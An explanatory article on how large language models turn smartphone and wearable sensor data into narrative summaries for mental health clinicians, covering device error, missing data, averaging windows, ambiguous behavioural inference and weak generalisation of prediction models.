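# Over-reliance on AI-written summaries of sensor data in mental health care, and the clinician's final authority

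## How sensor readings become a written summary

Smartphones and smartwatches record steps, heart rate, location and screen unlock times without the owner reporting anything, which researchers call passive sensing. In the past few years, several groups have given this data to large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text that write by predicting what comes next. The model writes a few paragraphs for a clinician about a patient's sleep, movement, phone use and probable mood. Developers call this summary a narrative.

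The practical worry is over-reliance, where a clinician accepts an AI-written summary when it would have been better to check it or keep to their own judgement. The usual safeguard is to give the clinician final authority, which means they are responsible for the decision and have both the power and the practical ability to accept, change or reject the summary's interpretation before it affects care. How well this safeguard can work depends partly on how the summary is produced.

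### What devices and questionnaires record

In *LENS*, Xu, Pillai and colleagues (2025) followed adults with major depressive disorder for 90 days using a Garmin watch and an Android app. They collected GPS traces, step counts, movement, heart rate, sleep and stress estimates, minutes of conversation, and the times when the phone was locked and unlocked. In *AWARE Narrator and the Utilization of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kojima and D'Alfonso (2024) used an open-source app that also logs the apps a person opens, notifications, calls and messages, nearby Bluetooth devices and Wi-Fi networks and, unless the participant masks it, typed text. Each stream is a sensor time series, a sequence of measurements in time order. The sleep and stress values, however, are estimates that the watch's software makes from signals such as movement and pulse, because a watch has no sensor for either.

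No sensor records mood, so researchers and clinicians have to ask patients about it. The PHQ-9 is a nine-item questionnaire on depression that patients fill in themselves. The PHQ-4 has two items on depression (feeling down, depressed or hopeless; little interest or pleasure in doing things) and two on anxiety. Patients rate how often each problem bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", so each pair of items has a total score from 0 to 6.

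Ecological momentary assessment (EMA) relies less on memory. The phone prompts people to fill in a short questionnaire during daily life; participants in the LENS study answered 14 items three times a day about the preceding four hours. EMA and PHQ scores can differ without either being wrong. *Integrating Data Visualizations Into Digital Mental Health Care* (Lim, Bodner and colleagues) describes a patient at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston whose daily depression ratings swung widely while his weekly PHQ-9 score stayed stable. Developers mostly use such self-reports as the reference, judging a narrative correct if it agrees with them.

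Clinicians want a summary because a phone that samples GPS and movement continuously can generate nearly a million data points per patient per day, according to Lim and colleagues, and nobody can read those in a short appointment. Relying on the patient's memory also has faults. According to the Boston group's page for its sensing app, *mindLAMP*, self-report is inconsistent and infrequent, and visits are snapshots of symptoms that fluctuate daily. Charts are only a partial solution. Zou, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, report that the experts who helped design their LLM dashboard found chart-heavy early versions hard to interpret, and the design moved towards text.

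### Four steps from watch to paragraph

Ruth, an invented patient, is in treatment for depression and sees her psychiatrist once a month. She wears a watch and has a sensing app on her phone. Data from both goes through four steps before it reaches the psychiatrist's screen, and a mistake can occur at any of them.

Ruth's watch first measures her pulse and movement, and its software uses these to estimate that she sleeps 6 hours 10 minutes a night. Another brand might have given a different figure. In Psychiatric Times' *Bringing Wearable Device Data Into Psychiatric Care* (2026), Scott Fears, chief medical officer of the US psychiatric provider Amae Health, discusses why data from Fitbit, Oura and Apple Watch differ. Ruth also left her watch on its charger for two of the fourteen nights.

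Next, software reduces the stream to features, such as average sleep or hours at home, over a day or a fortnight. Seemingly minor rules for this step can change the result a lot. If the program stores Ruth's two missing nights as zeros, her average sleep drops from 6 hours 10 minutes to 5 hours 17 minutes, and a reader cannot tell why from the final figure.

Working systems contain rules with similar risks. Zhang and colleagues' program defines home as the place with the most location points between 20:00 and 04:00, which for a nurse on night shifts would be the hospital. It also classes movement at up to 1 metre per second as walking and at 1 to 3 metres per second as running. Most adults walk at around 1.3 metres per second, so the program may record an ordinary walk to the shops as a run.

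Inference, the step from behaviour to mental state, starts from these features. Compared with the fortnight before, Ruth's sleep has fallen from 7 hours 20 minutes, her daily steps have fallen from 7,300 to 4,100, her time at home has risen from 15 to 19 hours a day, and she unlocks her phone a third less often. *OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that makes this step visible. Four LLM agents, which run on the same model with different instructions, each compare one domain (sleep, physical activity, mobility or phone use) across two periods. Their instructions include statements from the research literature about how that domain relates to depression or anxiety. Another agent combines the four assessments, and a final one uses the result to predict whether the person's PHQ-4 score has improved, stayed stable or worsened since their earlier answers.

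"Worsened" here means a rise of any size. One answer that moves from "not at all" to "several days" is enough.

In the literature, less movement, poorer sleep and more time at home tend to accompany depression, which suggests that Ruth is getting worse. But these findings are averages, and a badly sprained ankle would produce much the same numbers.

The last step is wording, and its product may be all that the psychiatrist reads:

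> Over the past two weeks, Ruth slept about 70 minutes less per night than in the two weeks before. She walked less, spent more time at home and used her phone less often. This pattern suggests social withdrawal and worsening depressive symptoms.

The sentences about sleep, walking and phone use restate features. The closing sentence is an inference, though it is written in the same tone. The data don't directly measure "social withdrawal"; they include Ruth's hours at home but not whether she had company. The wording of a summary can also affect later inferences. In OAK-Mind, agents pass their findings to one another as prose, so the agent that combines the domains uses a loose phrase from the sleep agent as evidence.

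### Three ways of giving a time series to an LLM

A language model takes in text, so a heart-rate curve must first be converted. The simplest way is to write out the numbers. Ji and colleagues do this with one value per day. One participant's input included the label "Time After Wake Up (min)" followed by fourteen values, most of them zero and none above three. The label presumably refers to minutes in bed after waking, but the line doesn't make this clear to a reader or to the model.

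Sensor readings must be heavily reduced before they are written as text, because LLMs accept only a limited length of input and the routines that split text into pieces for them handle long runs of digits badly. A single sensor that takes a reading every ten seconds produces 8,640 readings a day and about 121,000 a fortnight. Daily values keep the input short. For events, Zhang and colleagues' program writes one time-stamped sentence for each app opened or call made. One student's log from a September morning shows two calls to "person 6" of zero seconds each, then one of 610 seconds, which the researchers interpreted as a ten-minute conversation after several attempts to call.

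A second method is to plot the series and give the image to a model that accepts images. Two weeks of readings then fit into one input. But the model sees only the plot, so the choice of axes affects whether a fall of 300 steps looks small or large. Xu and colleagues list this kind of plotting bias among their reasons for avoiding images.

LENS uses a trained encoder, a neural network that turns stretches of signal into the form of input the LLM already uses for words. Software first rescales each stream of readings by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It writes the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum into the prompt, because after rescaling, a resting pulse of 55 and one of 95 could look alike. It then cuts the stream into patches of eight readings. Four hours of heart rate at ten-second intervals would give 1,440 readings, or 180 patches. The encoder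 converts each patch, along with a code for the position of every reading in it, into a list of 5,120 numbers, the same length as the lists the LLM uses to represent pieces of text. The LLM then processes signal and words as one sequence.

An encoder preserves much more of the signal but requires training data. Xu and colleagues trained their system on more than 100,000 pairs of sensor data and text, whereas Ji and colleagues needed no training examples. An encoder is also harder to audit, because a clinician can notice something wrong in a column of daily values or a chart, but not in 180 lists of 5,120 numbers.

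### Where a narrative enters care

Xu and colleagues intend LENS for use before an appointment, when the clinician of someone already in treatment would read a summary of the patient's recent state. A US neurologist asked for this timing in the American Medical Association's survey on wearable data, saying, "We need to have this data available prior to the clinic appointment" (AMA, 2026). Zou and colleagues also envisage use during the consultation. Between visits, a summary or an alert can prompt the care team to contact a patient. A summary can also be included in a draft clinical note, which the clinician edits and signs. The association similarly advises software developers to provide data before the visit, triaged alerts and note templates.

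These routes differ in how easily a clinician can check the text. Ruth's psychiatrist reads the paragraph just before seeing her, so he or she can ask about the ankle. When an alert arrives on a Tuesday night, the patient isn't there to ask. A sentence in a draft note stays in the record unless someone deletes it.

### Use in clinics by late 2026

Most of the systems described so far are research prototypes. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated theirs on one week of data from one university student. Zou and colleagues tested MIND with 16 clinicians in simulated patient encounters, and Ji and colleagues ran OAK-Mind, published in November 2026, on research datasets. No narrative guided anyone's treatment in these studies.

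Some clinics use phone data in treatment, and not all of them have a model write the summary. *The Digital Clinic*, the Boston group's account of its own service, describes a fully operating clinic that treats patients remotely and shares data reports with them every week. Python scripts generate the reports as charts of symptom scores over time, sleep, and correlations between behaviour and mood, with coloured gauges that turn red when too much data is missing. A "digital navigator", a trained staff member who is not a therapist, interprets the charts with the patient in a weekly half-hour session and then writes a note for the clinician. Lim and colleagues report that if the two disagree about what a pattern means, the navigator gives priority to the patient's account.

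Amae Health has seven clinics and treats more severe illnesses, such as schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. On 4 August 2026 it announced a collaboration with Google Health Enterprise to bring wearable data into its care model (Amae Health, 2026). According to Fierce Healthcare's *Amae Health teams up with Google Health to integrate wearables data*, Amae will give patients Fitbits, and its clinicians will receive regular summaries of sleep, exercise and heart rate variability if patients consent. The article does not specify whether an LLM, a fixed template or a member of staff will write the summaries.

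Reports also differ on whether alerts are already part of the system. Pennic (2026), in *Amae Health Collaborates with Google Health Enterprise to Drive Precision Psychiatry*, describes real-time alerts to psychiatrists as part of it. Fierce Healthcare places algorithmic warnings of decline in the company's "ideal future" and calls the predictive model behind them a long-term goal, which seems the safer reading. Fears told Psychiatric Times (2026) that the more complex signals still require a human layer of interpretation. Amae reports that 2% to 3% of its treated patients return to hospital within 30 days, against a typical 20% to 25%, but Psychiatric Times' *Cutting Rehospitalizations in Psychiatry* (2026) notes that biomarkers' role in this remains unproven.

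Some products openly use generative AI for such summaries. Validic's *Personal Health Data Finally Simplified* (2025) announces the launch of Sparks, the data company's service for turning readings from wearables and medical devices into summaries for health systems and care teams. Validic sells Sparks to health care in general rather than to psychiatry, and a launch announcement is not evidence of use. Google has also built an LLM-based health coach for Fitbit, but it is designed for the wearer rather than a clinician.

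The best data on uptake come from the AMA survey of 2,222 physicians in six countries between January and early March 2026. Only 3% had never reviewed wearable data. Eighty-five physicians had made it part of their clinical workflow. They made up 6% of respondents in the United States, 5% in Germany, 4% in Canada, 2% in both Spain and the United Kingdom, and 1% in France. Concerns about accuracy and legal liability hold many back, as does the difficulty of getting the data into patient records. John Whyte, the association's chief executive, told Healthcare Brew that a tool was less valuable to him if it did not help "synthesize data that I can ultimately oversee".

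The survey's breakdown by specialty doesn't include psychiatry. Cardiology has the highest share at 11%, and neurology has 2%. The survey also covered consumer wearable data in any form, not only LLM-written summaries. The number of mental health clinicians who read such summaries in routine care is therefore unknown, and probably very small.

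## What a summary leaves out of the raw signal

Information is lost when two different recordings would produce the same text, so that a reader cannot tell which one it describes. For example, two very different fortnights of sleep can be summarised in the same sentence. This loss has five main sources. The device maker's software estimates sleep by its own rules, and the watch records nothing while it is charging. Averaging reduces many values to one, and the choice of time window determines which hours or days that value covers. The LLM also mentions some results and omits others.

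Some of the detail that a summary leaves out can be recovered. If the system stores nightly values, a clinician can open them to see individual nights instead of an average, choose another time window, or find what the LLM omitted. But nobody can recover a night that the watch did not record, and outsiders can rarely check the rules the watch's maker uses to process the signal.

### Three patients who "averaged seven hours"

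A summary could truthfully state that three patients with the same model of watch each averaged seven hours of sleep, even if their records over 14 nights were very different. Suppose patient A sleeps 7.0 hours every night. Patient B sleeps 8.6 hours on ten nights and 3.0 hours on four consecutive nights, which gives the same 98-hour total as A. Patient C has eight recorded nights of 7.0 hours and left the watch off for the other six, so C's average covers only those eight nights.

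| Patient | Nights recorded | Mean (hours) | Standard deviation (hours) | Shortest recorded night (hours) | Longest recorded run of nights under 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 of 14 | 7.0 | 0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| B | 14 of 14 | 7.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4 |
| C | 8 of 14 | 7.0 | 0 | 7.0 | 0 |

The standard deviation, which measures how far the nights typically lie from the mean, distinguishes B from A, but only the number of recorded nights distinguishes C from A. C's real average would be 5.3 hours rather than seven if C slept 3 hours on each of the missing nights, and 7.9 if C slept 9.

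Other familiar statistics have similar limits. B's median night is 8.6 hours, which hides the short nights. The standard deviation ignores order, so it would be 2.6 hours whether B's short nights came together or were scattered over the fortnight. Adding up the size of the changes from each night to the next does reflect order. The total is 11.2 hours if the four short nights fall together in the middle of the fortnight, and 44.8 hours if longer nights separate them. In *Passive Monitoring for Detecting Hypomanic Symptoms in Bipolar Disorder*, Halabi, Alda and colleagues (2026) computed this total as one of 12 measures for each variable they took from a sensor ring and from daily self-ratings.

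Four short nights in a row would make a clinician ask about hypomania, a period of raised or irritable mood and increased energy that is milder than mania and occurs in bipolar disorder. The current American diagnostic manual, DSM-5-TR, requires symptoms for most of the time over four consecutive days, according to Hopkins Guides. That threshold is partly a convention, and critics have called it arbitrary and argue that shorter episodes are very common (Miller, Dennehy and Suppes, 2016, *The Prevalence and Diagnostic Validity of Short-Duration Hypomanic Episodes*). A clinician would also notice the figure of three hours, because the DSM-5 criteria for mania, reproduced in a Macmillan textbook table, give feeling rested after only three hours of sleep as an example of a decreased need for sleep.

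B's record doesn't show whether B felt rested or had a distinct change in mood and energy. The diagnosis requires that change and at least three symptoms from a list on which sleep is only one item. B might have been nursing a sick child, working to a deadline or lying awake in pain, so the four nights justify only asking B about them.

The review *From Pharmacological Trigger to Manic State* reports that sleep disturbance was the most robust early symptom across 17 studies of the run-up to mania, with a median prevalence of 77%. It adds that prospective evidence is thinner, and that in the most-cited prospective test, sleep deficit predicted depressive symptoms over six months but not mania.

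Average sleep duration may give little warning of a mood episode, even shortly before it starts. Ulrichsen, Mühlbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Can Sleep Parameters Predict Upcoming Mood Episodes in Bipolar Disorder?*, followed 29 people with bipolar disorder for a year. Participants marked each hour as asleep or awake in an app, and psychologists assessed them every two weeks. Mean sleep was 7.87 hours when participants were well and 7.52 hours in the week before a hypomanic or manic episode. It was lowest, at 7.02 hours, more than two weeks into an episode. Sleep duration did not significantly distinguish the two weeks before such an episode from periods when participants were well. Regularity was somewhat more informative, since people fell asleep and woke at more consistent times than usual before an episode.

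Researchers don't agree on which change in regularity to look for. The review *Sleep and psychiatric disorders* concludes that greater night-to-night variability predicts relapse in bipolar disorder, while average duration is less informative. But Halabi and colleagues found that sleep and activity became more regular during hypomanic symptoms. These studies measure different things (timing or duration, before an episode or during it), so the findings may be compatible. Both depend on differences between nights, which an average doesn't show.

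### What the watch counts as sleep

The example assumes that the watch measures sleep correctly. In *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices*, Schyvens, Peters and colleagues (2025) tested such devices on 62 adults who spent a night in a sleep laboratory. They compared the devices with polysomnography, the reference method, which records brain activity, eye movements and muscle tone.

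On average, all six devices overestimated total sleep, from 6 minutes (Fitbit Sense) to 40 minutes (Withings Scanwatch), although the difference was not statistically significant for the two Fitbit models. Errors for individual sleepers were much larger. The 95% limits of agreement, a range that should contain 95% of the differences, ran from 125 minutes under to 137 minutes over for the Fitbit Sense. The Apple Watch Series 8 had the narrowest range, from 38 minutes under to 78 minutes over.

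The devices were worst at detecting wakefulness. They labelled more than 90% of true sleep correctly but only 29% to 52% of true waking time. An accelerometer registers movement, and people who lie awake are often still. The Garmin Vivosmart 4 recorded an average of 4 minutes awake after falling asleep, while polysomnography recorded 42. Overestimating sleep is a problem in psychiatry because a patient with insomnia who lies awake but still from 3 to 6 a.m. may be recorded as sleeping soundly.

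A wrist device infers heart rate by shining light into the skin and measuring changes in blood volume. Schyvens and colleagues note that movement, skin pigmentation, tissue thickness, ambient light and temperature can all affect the reading. Devices also use this signal to estimate heart rate variability and sleep stages, so an error in it can also distort those estimates. Kutcher, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder*, reviewed 57 studies and found mixed results on heart rate variability across settings and methods. If a summary says only that heart rate variability fell, the clinician can't tell whether the patient changed or the strap was loose.

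Averaging reduces errors of this kind, which is one good reason to do it. *Comparing wearable and nearable devices for sleep monitoring* compares a wrist device and a radar-based sensor in home use. The two agreed closely on sleep duration overall, but on a single night their estimates could differ by −74 to +67 minutes. If such differences are independent from night to night, the range for a 14-night average shrinks to about 19 minutes either way. The 70-minute fall in Ruth's fortnightly average is then too large for random error to explain easily, whereas a 70-minute fall on one night would mean little. B's short nights, 5.6 hours below the others, stand out even without averaging.

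Averaging doesn't reduce a constant error, but comparing a patient with their own earlier weeks cancels it, provided the device stays the same. Going by the average errors that Schyvens and colleagues measured, a patient who switched from a Fitbit Sense to a Withings Scanwatch between appointments would seem to gain 34 minutes of sleep a night. A software update from the maker could have a similar effect, and the summary would probably present it as a change in the patient.

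### Nights with no data

C's six missing nights are more than average but not extreme. In the study by Halabi and colleagues, 178 people with bipolar disorder wore an Oura ring for up to two years, and 23.8% of the sleep data and 15.0% of the daily activity data were missing, even though the team paid participants for taking part. Even in the sleep laboratory, where staff charged and synchronised every device, Schyvens and colleagues lost all or part of the night's data for 18 of 43 people wearing the Garmin and 15 of 35 wearing the Apple Watch.

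*Dropout, Attrition, Adherence, and Compliance in Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment Studies* (Astill Wright, 2026) pooled 77 studies covering 17,123 people with depression or bipolar disorder. Adherence was 64%, and 28% of participants dropped out. The studies varied greatly, so neither figure predicts what a particular clinic would see. Most of the studies involved questionnaires, but passive monitoring did not do significantly better than active monitoring.

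Published studies often don't report how large the gaps in their data are. Twenty of those 77 studies did not report adherence. In *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction*, a review of depression research, only two of nine studies reported it, and *A systematic review of passive data for remote monitoring* found that few studies of psychosis reported how much data was missing. A developer who uses this research to learn which patterns accompany illness may therefore not know which patients' bad weeks are missing from it.

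Whether data go missing more often when people are unwell seems to depend on the illness. Hurwitz, Connelly and colleagues (2026), in *Population differences in wearable device wear time*, analysed data from 11,901 Fitbit owners in a US research programme. The share of days on which people wore the device was 6 percentage points lower among those with depressive symptoms than among those without, and 7.5 points lower among those with anhedonia, the loss of pleasure in things. Many researchers discard any day with less than ten hours of wear. A version of that rule made the imbalance much worse, removing 74.4% of days from people with major depressive disorder and 20.9% from people without it. The depressed group took an estimated 999 fewer steps a day under the rule, but 796 fewer when the researchers kept every day and adjusted for hours worn.

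The 74.4% figure needs care, however, because Hurwitz and colleagues counted an hour as worn only if it contained steps. A day in bed with the watch on would therefore look much like a day without it, and some of the discarded days may have been the patients' worst. The study is also better evidence about differences between people than about changes within one person. One before-and-after comparison found no significant extra fall in wear after a psychiatric diagnosis, and another found a fall of only 0.42 hours a day relative to healthy controls.

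In bipolar disorder, by contrast, Halabi and colleagues found fewer gaps during weeks of hypomanic symptoms than when participants were well (11.4% against 15.1% for activity, and 7.8% against 24.2% for daily mood ratings). The difference for sleep data was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. In a non-clinical sample, *Within- and Between-Individual Compliance in Mobile Health* found no link between self-reported depression and missing data, but people in paid employment had more gaps in their smartwatch activity data.

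A clinician can't read C's missing nights as a sign of anything in particular. Kőrösi, Rafael and Kósa (2026) point out in *When Missing Data Speak* that patients may stop monitoring because they are getting worse or because they feel better and no longer see the need, and a flat battery leaves the same gap. Some missing data doesn't show up as a gap. In research on older adults with depression, *Smartphone-Based Passive Sensing of Activity Levels and Behavioral Activation During Psychosocial Interventions* notes that days when someone sets the phone aside are indistinguishable from days of true low activity.

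Software can also conceal gaps by filling them. If a program gives each of C's missing nights the average of the other eight, C's record becomes identical to A's. Halabi and colleagues used a more careful method, estimating missing values from similar days of the same participant, and only within stretches at least 80% complete. Other ways of handling the gaps gave similar overall results, which is reassuring for a study of patterns across many people. But the method would not help C, whose fortnight is 57% complete and would fail the 80% rule.

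### How the time window decides what can be seen

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that LENS, which analyses four hours at a time, may miss signs of relapse that build over months. A fortnightly summary can miss them too. If a patient's nightly sleep falls steadily by an hour over 90 days, the average for each fortnight is only about nine minutes lower than for the one before, which is well within the device's error. A summary that always compares the latest fortnight with the previous one could therefore report "no meaningful change" six times in a row, even though the loss would be obvious in a comparison with the patient's sleep three months earlier.

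To show a fast change, an average needs to cover a short window, or at least one that starts on the right day. Suppose software splits B's fortnight into two weeks. If all four short nights fall in the second week, the weekly averages are 8.6 and 5.4 hours, and the drop is clear. If the weeks start on a different day, so that two of the same short nights fall at the end of the first week and two at the start of the second, both averages are 7.0 hours and the drop doesn't show.

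A daily value, such as those Ji and colleagues gave to OAK-Mind, leaves out timing within the day. Six thousand steps might be an ordinary day or a quiet day followed by two hours of pacing at three in the morning. In one study that Kutcher and colleagues reviewed, step counts in the eight hours before sunrise were important for predicting depressive, manic and hypomanic episodes. In another, inpatients with bipolar disorder were overactive in the morning and underactive in the evening, while those with major depression showed the opposite pattern, so a patient from each group could have the same daily total.

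Summaries can also be too infrequent. Another study in the same review found that variability within the night was the earliest sign of an approaching hypomanic episode, appearing a median of three days before it began. If Ruth's psychiatrist reads a summary once a month, they would usually see such a sign too late to act on it, however well the summary described the data. Less is known about slow changes, because 24 of the 57 studies monitored people for 100 days or less.

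### What the LLM does not mention

An LLM may receive all the nightly values and still leave some out of its summary. Xu and colleagues measured one form of omission by having another LLM judge how fully each narrative covered the symptoms patients had reported in questionnaires. LENS scored 0.80, compared with 0.74 for a model that received the data as plots and 0.61 for one that received them as written-out numbers.

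These scores concern symptoms, not events in the sensor data, so a narrative that covered the symptoms could leave out four short nights without scoring lower. The omission is also hard for a reader to notice. A wrong figure can look odd, but a paragraph that never mentions the four nights reads as smoothly as one about a patient who slept well throughout. Xu and colleagues warn that over-reliance on automated summaries may obscure critical nuances in the raw data.

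### How much loss is acceptable

Developers can reply that a summary is meant to discard data because most raw readings don't matter, and there is good evidence for this. Halabi and colleagues tested how well models could tell weeks with hypomanic symptoms from weeks without, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models that used daily values scored 0.90 for activity and 0.91 for sleep, while those that used finer detail within days or nights scored 0.74 for each. The difference is substantial, and discarding detail seems to have removed more noise than signal. However, only 43 participants had such symptoms, and the models recognised symptoms that were already present instead of forecasting them.

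Those models reduced each day to a few values and then measured how the values varied from day to day. Regularity was the most useful thing they measured. The study therefore supports summarising a day, but not replacing a fortnight with its mean.

So the acceptable amount of loss depends on what the clinician needs to know. A practical test is to take a clinical question and ask whether two patients with different answers could receive the same text. If they could, the text cannot answer that question. The questions should come from practice. In interviews and a design study with 41 mental health clinicians, Adler, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Detection*, found that they saw uses for passive data in identifying a patient's main problems, choosing behaviours to change and following the response to treatment. Applied to the sentence "the patient averaged seven hours of sleep over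 the past two weeks", the test gives these results:

| Clinical question | Does the sentence answer it? | What the text would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Is the patient sleeping far too little overall? | For A and B, roughly; for C, no | Number of nights recorded |
| Were there several very short nights in a row? | No | Length and dates of the shortest nights |
| Has sleep changed since the new prescription? | No | Averages before and after that date, from the same device |
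| Was the patient up and about at night? | No | Activity by time of day |
| Does the patient lie awake for hours? | No | The patient's own account, since watches detect this poorly |

Most of these repairs take little effort. For B, it would be enough to write one line saying that the patient averaged 7.0 hours over 14 recorded nights but slept about 3 hours on each of the four nights from 6 to 9 May. The psychiatrist could then ask what happened that week.

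Some questions can't be foreseen, though. B's partner might call two weeks later to report a spending spree, and the psychiatrist would then want to know how B slept around those dates. If the system has kept only the summary, the psychiatrist can't find out.

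## Why the same behaviour can mean different mental states

A summary could keep every detail of the sensor record and still be wrong about the patient's mood. Anyone with the location data can check that Ruth spent 19 hours a day at home, but worsening depression is only one of several possible reasons. To choose between them, a reader needs information that phones and watches mostly don't collect.

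### A raised pulse and a week at home

Suppose a watch records a pulse of 115 for twenty minutes. If the step count is high, the patient was probably exercising. If the patient was sitting still, the cause might be a panic attack, an argument, a fever or strong coffee. It could also be medication, since tricyclic antidepressants and the antipsychotic clozapine tend to raise heart rate. An LLM that describes the episode as "acute stress" gives one explanation without evidence for it.

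Developers can exclude some of these explanations by using only pulse data recorded during sleep, when nobody is exercising or arguing. The review *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions* lists a study in which pulse during sleep was the most consistent marker of how ill participants were. But a fever or a new drug can still raise the pulse at night.

A week at home has even more possible causes, and several of them change the other sensor readings in similar ways. These are typical patterns, with many exceptions:

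| Reason for staying in | Steps | Sleep | Phone use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worsening depression | Fewer | Shorter, longer or broken | Less, or more at night |
| Sprained ankle | Fewer | Sometimes broken by pain | Often more |
| Exams | Fewer | Shorter and later | Less, or more at night |
| New baby | Fewer | Broken | Often more at night |

Depression is hard to identify from sensor data partly because it can make people sleep less or more. The PHQ-9 has a single item for both trouble sleeping and sleeping too much.

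The likelihood that a change in behaviour reflects worsening depression also depends on how common its other causes are. Suppose that 10 of a clinic's 100 patients are getting worse in a given fortnight, and that 6 of those 10 spend much more time at home. Suppose that one in five of the other 90, or 18 patients, also stay in more because of a cold, a deadline or bad weather. Only 6 of the 24 patients with this pattern are then getting worse. The pattern is three times as common among patients who are deteriorating, so it is a good reason to ask the patient about it. But if AI summaries reported worsening depression for all 24, they would be wrong about 18 of them.

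When a patient with bipolar disorder goes out more, it could be a sign of recovery or the start of a manic episode. The same review describes a study in which time at home rose with depressive symptoms, and visits to more places accompanied manic symptoms.

Phone use is similarly ambiguous. Ji and colleagues gave OAK-Mind's agents statements from the literature that link a modest rise in phone use to easing depression, but frequent unlocking to higher anxiety. By these rules, the fall in Ruth's unlocks suggests both that her depression is worsening and that her anxiety is easing.

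### Differences between people and changes within one person

Most research on behaviour and mood compares people with each other. Terhorst, Knauer and colleagues (2024), in *The Relation Between Passively Collected GPS Mobility Metrics and Depressive Symptoms*, distinguish two kinds of correlation. A between-person correlation shows whether people who spend more time at home tend to be more depressed than people who spend less. A within-person correlation shows whether one person tends to be more depressed in the weeks when he or she spends more time at home. Ruth's psychiatrist needs to know about the within-person correlation, and it can have the opposite sign, as in this invented example:

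| Patient | Hours at home per day in three successive fortnights | PHQ-9 score in the same fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Dan | 12, 13, 14 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Eva | 15, 16, 17 | 10, 9, 8 |
| Farid | 18, 19, 20 | 14, 13, 12 |

Farid spends the most time at home and is the most depressed, while Dan is lowest on both. Across all nine pairs, the correlation is 0.84, and the best-fitting straight line rises by 1.1 points for each extra hour at home. Yet each patient's score fell by a point with every extra hour. Between the first fortnight and the third, the line predicts a rise of about 2 points in Farid's score, but it fell by 2. This could happen if long illness generally keeps people at home, but a quiet spell helps each of them recover.

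Adler and colleagues showed 20 clinicians data from four people in a US study of smartphone sensing and depression. In two of the records, depression scores rose along with time at home or night-time phone use, as earlier research would suggest. In the other two, depression scores fell while time at home or night-time phone use rose. The researchers chose these records for the contrast, so the records don't show how common such cases are.

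The clinicians explained the unexpected records in different ways. For the patient who used the phone more at night but felt better, one suggested night shifts and another a meditation app. For the patient who felt better with more time at home, one thought that staying in might relieve anxiety. Some drew on their own lives. One was much happier at home, while another found that a day indoors felt very different from a day with a walk. Only 6 of the 20 felt they understood the patient better after seeing the unexpected phone data, compared with 12 when phone use and symptoms rose together.

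Even between people, the correlations are weak. Terhorst and colleagues pooled 19 studies with 2,930 participants. Depressive symptoms had a correlation of 0.10 with time at home (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.19) and −0.25 with distance travelled. Squaring these correlations shows that depressive symptoms share about 1% of their variation with time at home and about 6% with distance travelled. The true correlations may be weaker still, because they found signs of publication bias. Only three studies reported within-person correlations, and these varied too much to pool.

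Results from other within-person studies are mixed. Ji and colleagues cite a study by Stamatis and colleagues in which time at home was associated with later depressive symptoms. They also cite one by Sewall and colleagues in which smartphone and social media use had mostly small and non-significant links to later depression, anxiety and isolation.

Adler and colleagues suggest two reasons why such links vary from person to person. The first is that depression itself varies. They cite a study of 3,703 people with major depressive disorder that found over 1,030 combinations of symptoms, the most common of which applied to only 1.8% of participants. The second is that people report symptoms differently. One clinician imagined an executive who is used to five hours of sleep and now gets eight. The executive might report sleeping too much, although eight hours could well be healthier.

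### How models perform on new groups

If behaviour and mood were linked in the same way everywhere, a model trained on one group would also work on another. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLOBEM Dataset*, tested this with 497 students at a US university. They collected phone and Fitbit data for ten weeks each spring from 2018 to 2021, and some students took part in more than one year. They ran 18 algorithms to detect whether a student's questionnaire score indicated at least mild symptoms. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of symptomatic cases and the share of symptom-free cases that an algorithm identifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

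When the algorithms learned from the first 80% of each student's data and predicted the rest, the best one scored 0.691. On data from a year it had not learned from, it scored 0.502, which is about chance. No algorithm scored above 0.547 on an unseen year. These low scores are unsurprising because single features tracked symptoms so weakly. The strongest correlations with symptoms in the GLOBEM data, for sleep duration and night-time phone unlocks, were just above 0.1.

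The same data were much more informative about which person and which year they came from. A simple classifier trained on data from 100 students correctly identified the year of a daily record, out of four, 91% of the time. Another, trained on 50 days of data from each participant, matched 46% of records to the right participant out of 705. (Students who took part in several years counted once for each year.) An algorithm meant to detect depression in such data can therefore easily learn the habits of particular people or the circumstances of a particular year instead.

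The clearest example is the pandemic, when average daily steps in 2020 and 2021 were nearly 50% lower than in the two years before. Yet the share of weekly questionnaires showing at least mild symptoms stayed at around 47%, varying by about 3 percentage points between years. A model trained before the pandemic to associate low step counts with depression would have flagged almost everyone in spring 2020.

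Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well*, found a similar drop when they moved from students to the general population. They measured performance with AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with symptoms than to one without, so 0.5 is again chance. Their GPS model reached 0.82 among 57 students on one campus, but the same procedure reached 0.57 among 5,262 app users across the United States. A model using demographic details such as age and gender instead of GPS data did slightly better in the national sample, at 0.59.

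One possible explanation is that students live similar lives, so an unusual week stands out. If so, separate models for groups of similar people should do better. Müller and colleagues trained such models for groups defined by age, gender, education, ethnicity, sexual orientation, urban or rural residence, and pairs of these. The average AUC was 0.52, and the best was 0.65. Grouping people by how they moved around didn't help either. These results make it more likely that the student figure was partly due to the small sample. Adler and colleagues also point out this risk for models built on narrow groups.

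More recent work doesn't change this picture much. *How do machine learning models perform in the detection of depression*, a review covering undergraduates, rated the certainty of evidence as very low in every study it included, partly because few studies had clinicians assess the participants. *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Large Language Models* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used data from 215 students in the College Experience study at Dartmouth College. Its models used one week's behaviour to predict whether a student's PHQ-4 score at the end of the next week would be normal, mild, moderate or severe. The best model scored 0.58 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives the rare severe cases as much weight as the common normal ones. The large language models generally scored lower than the other models.

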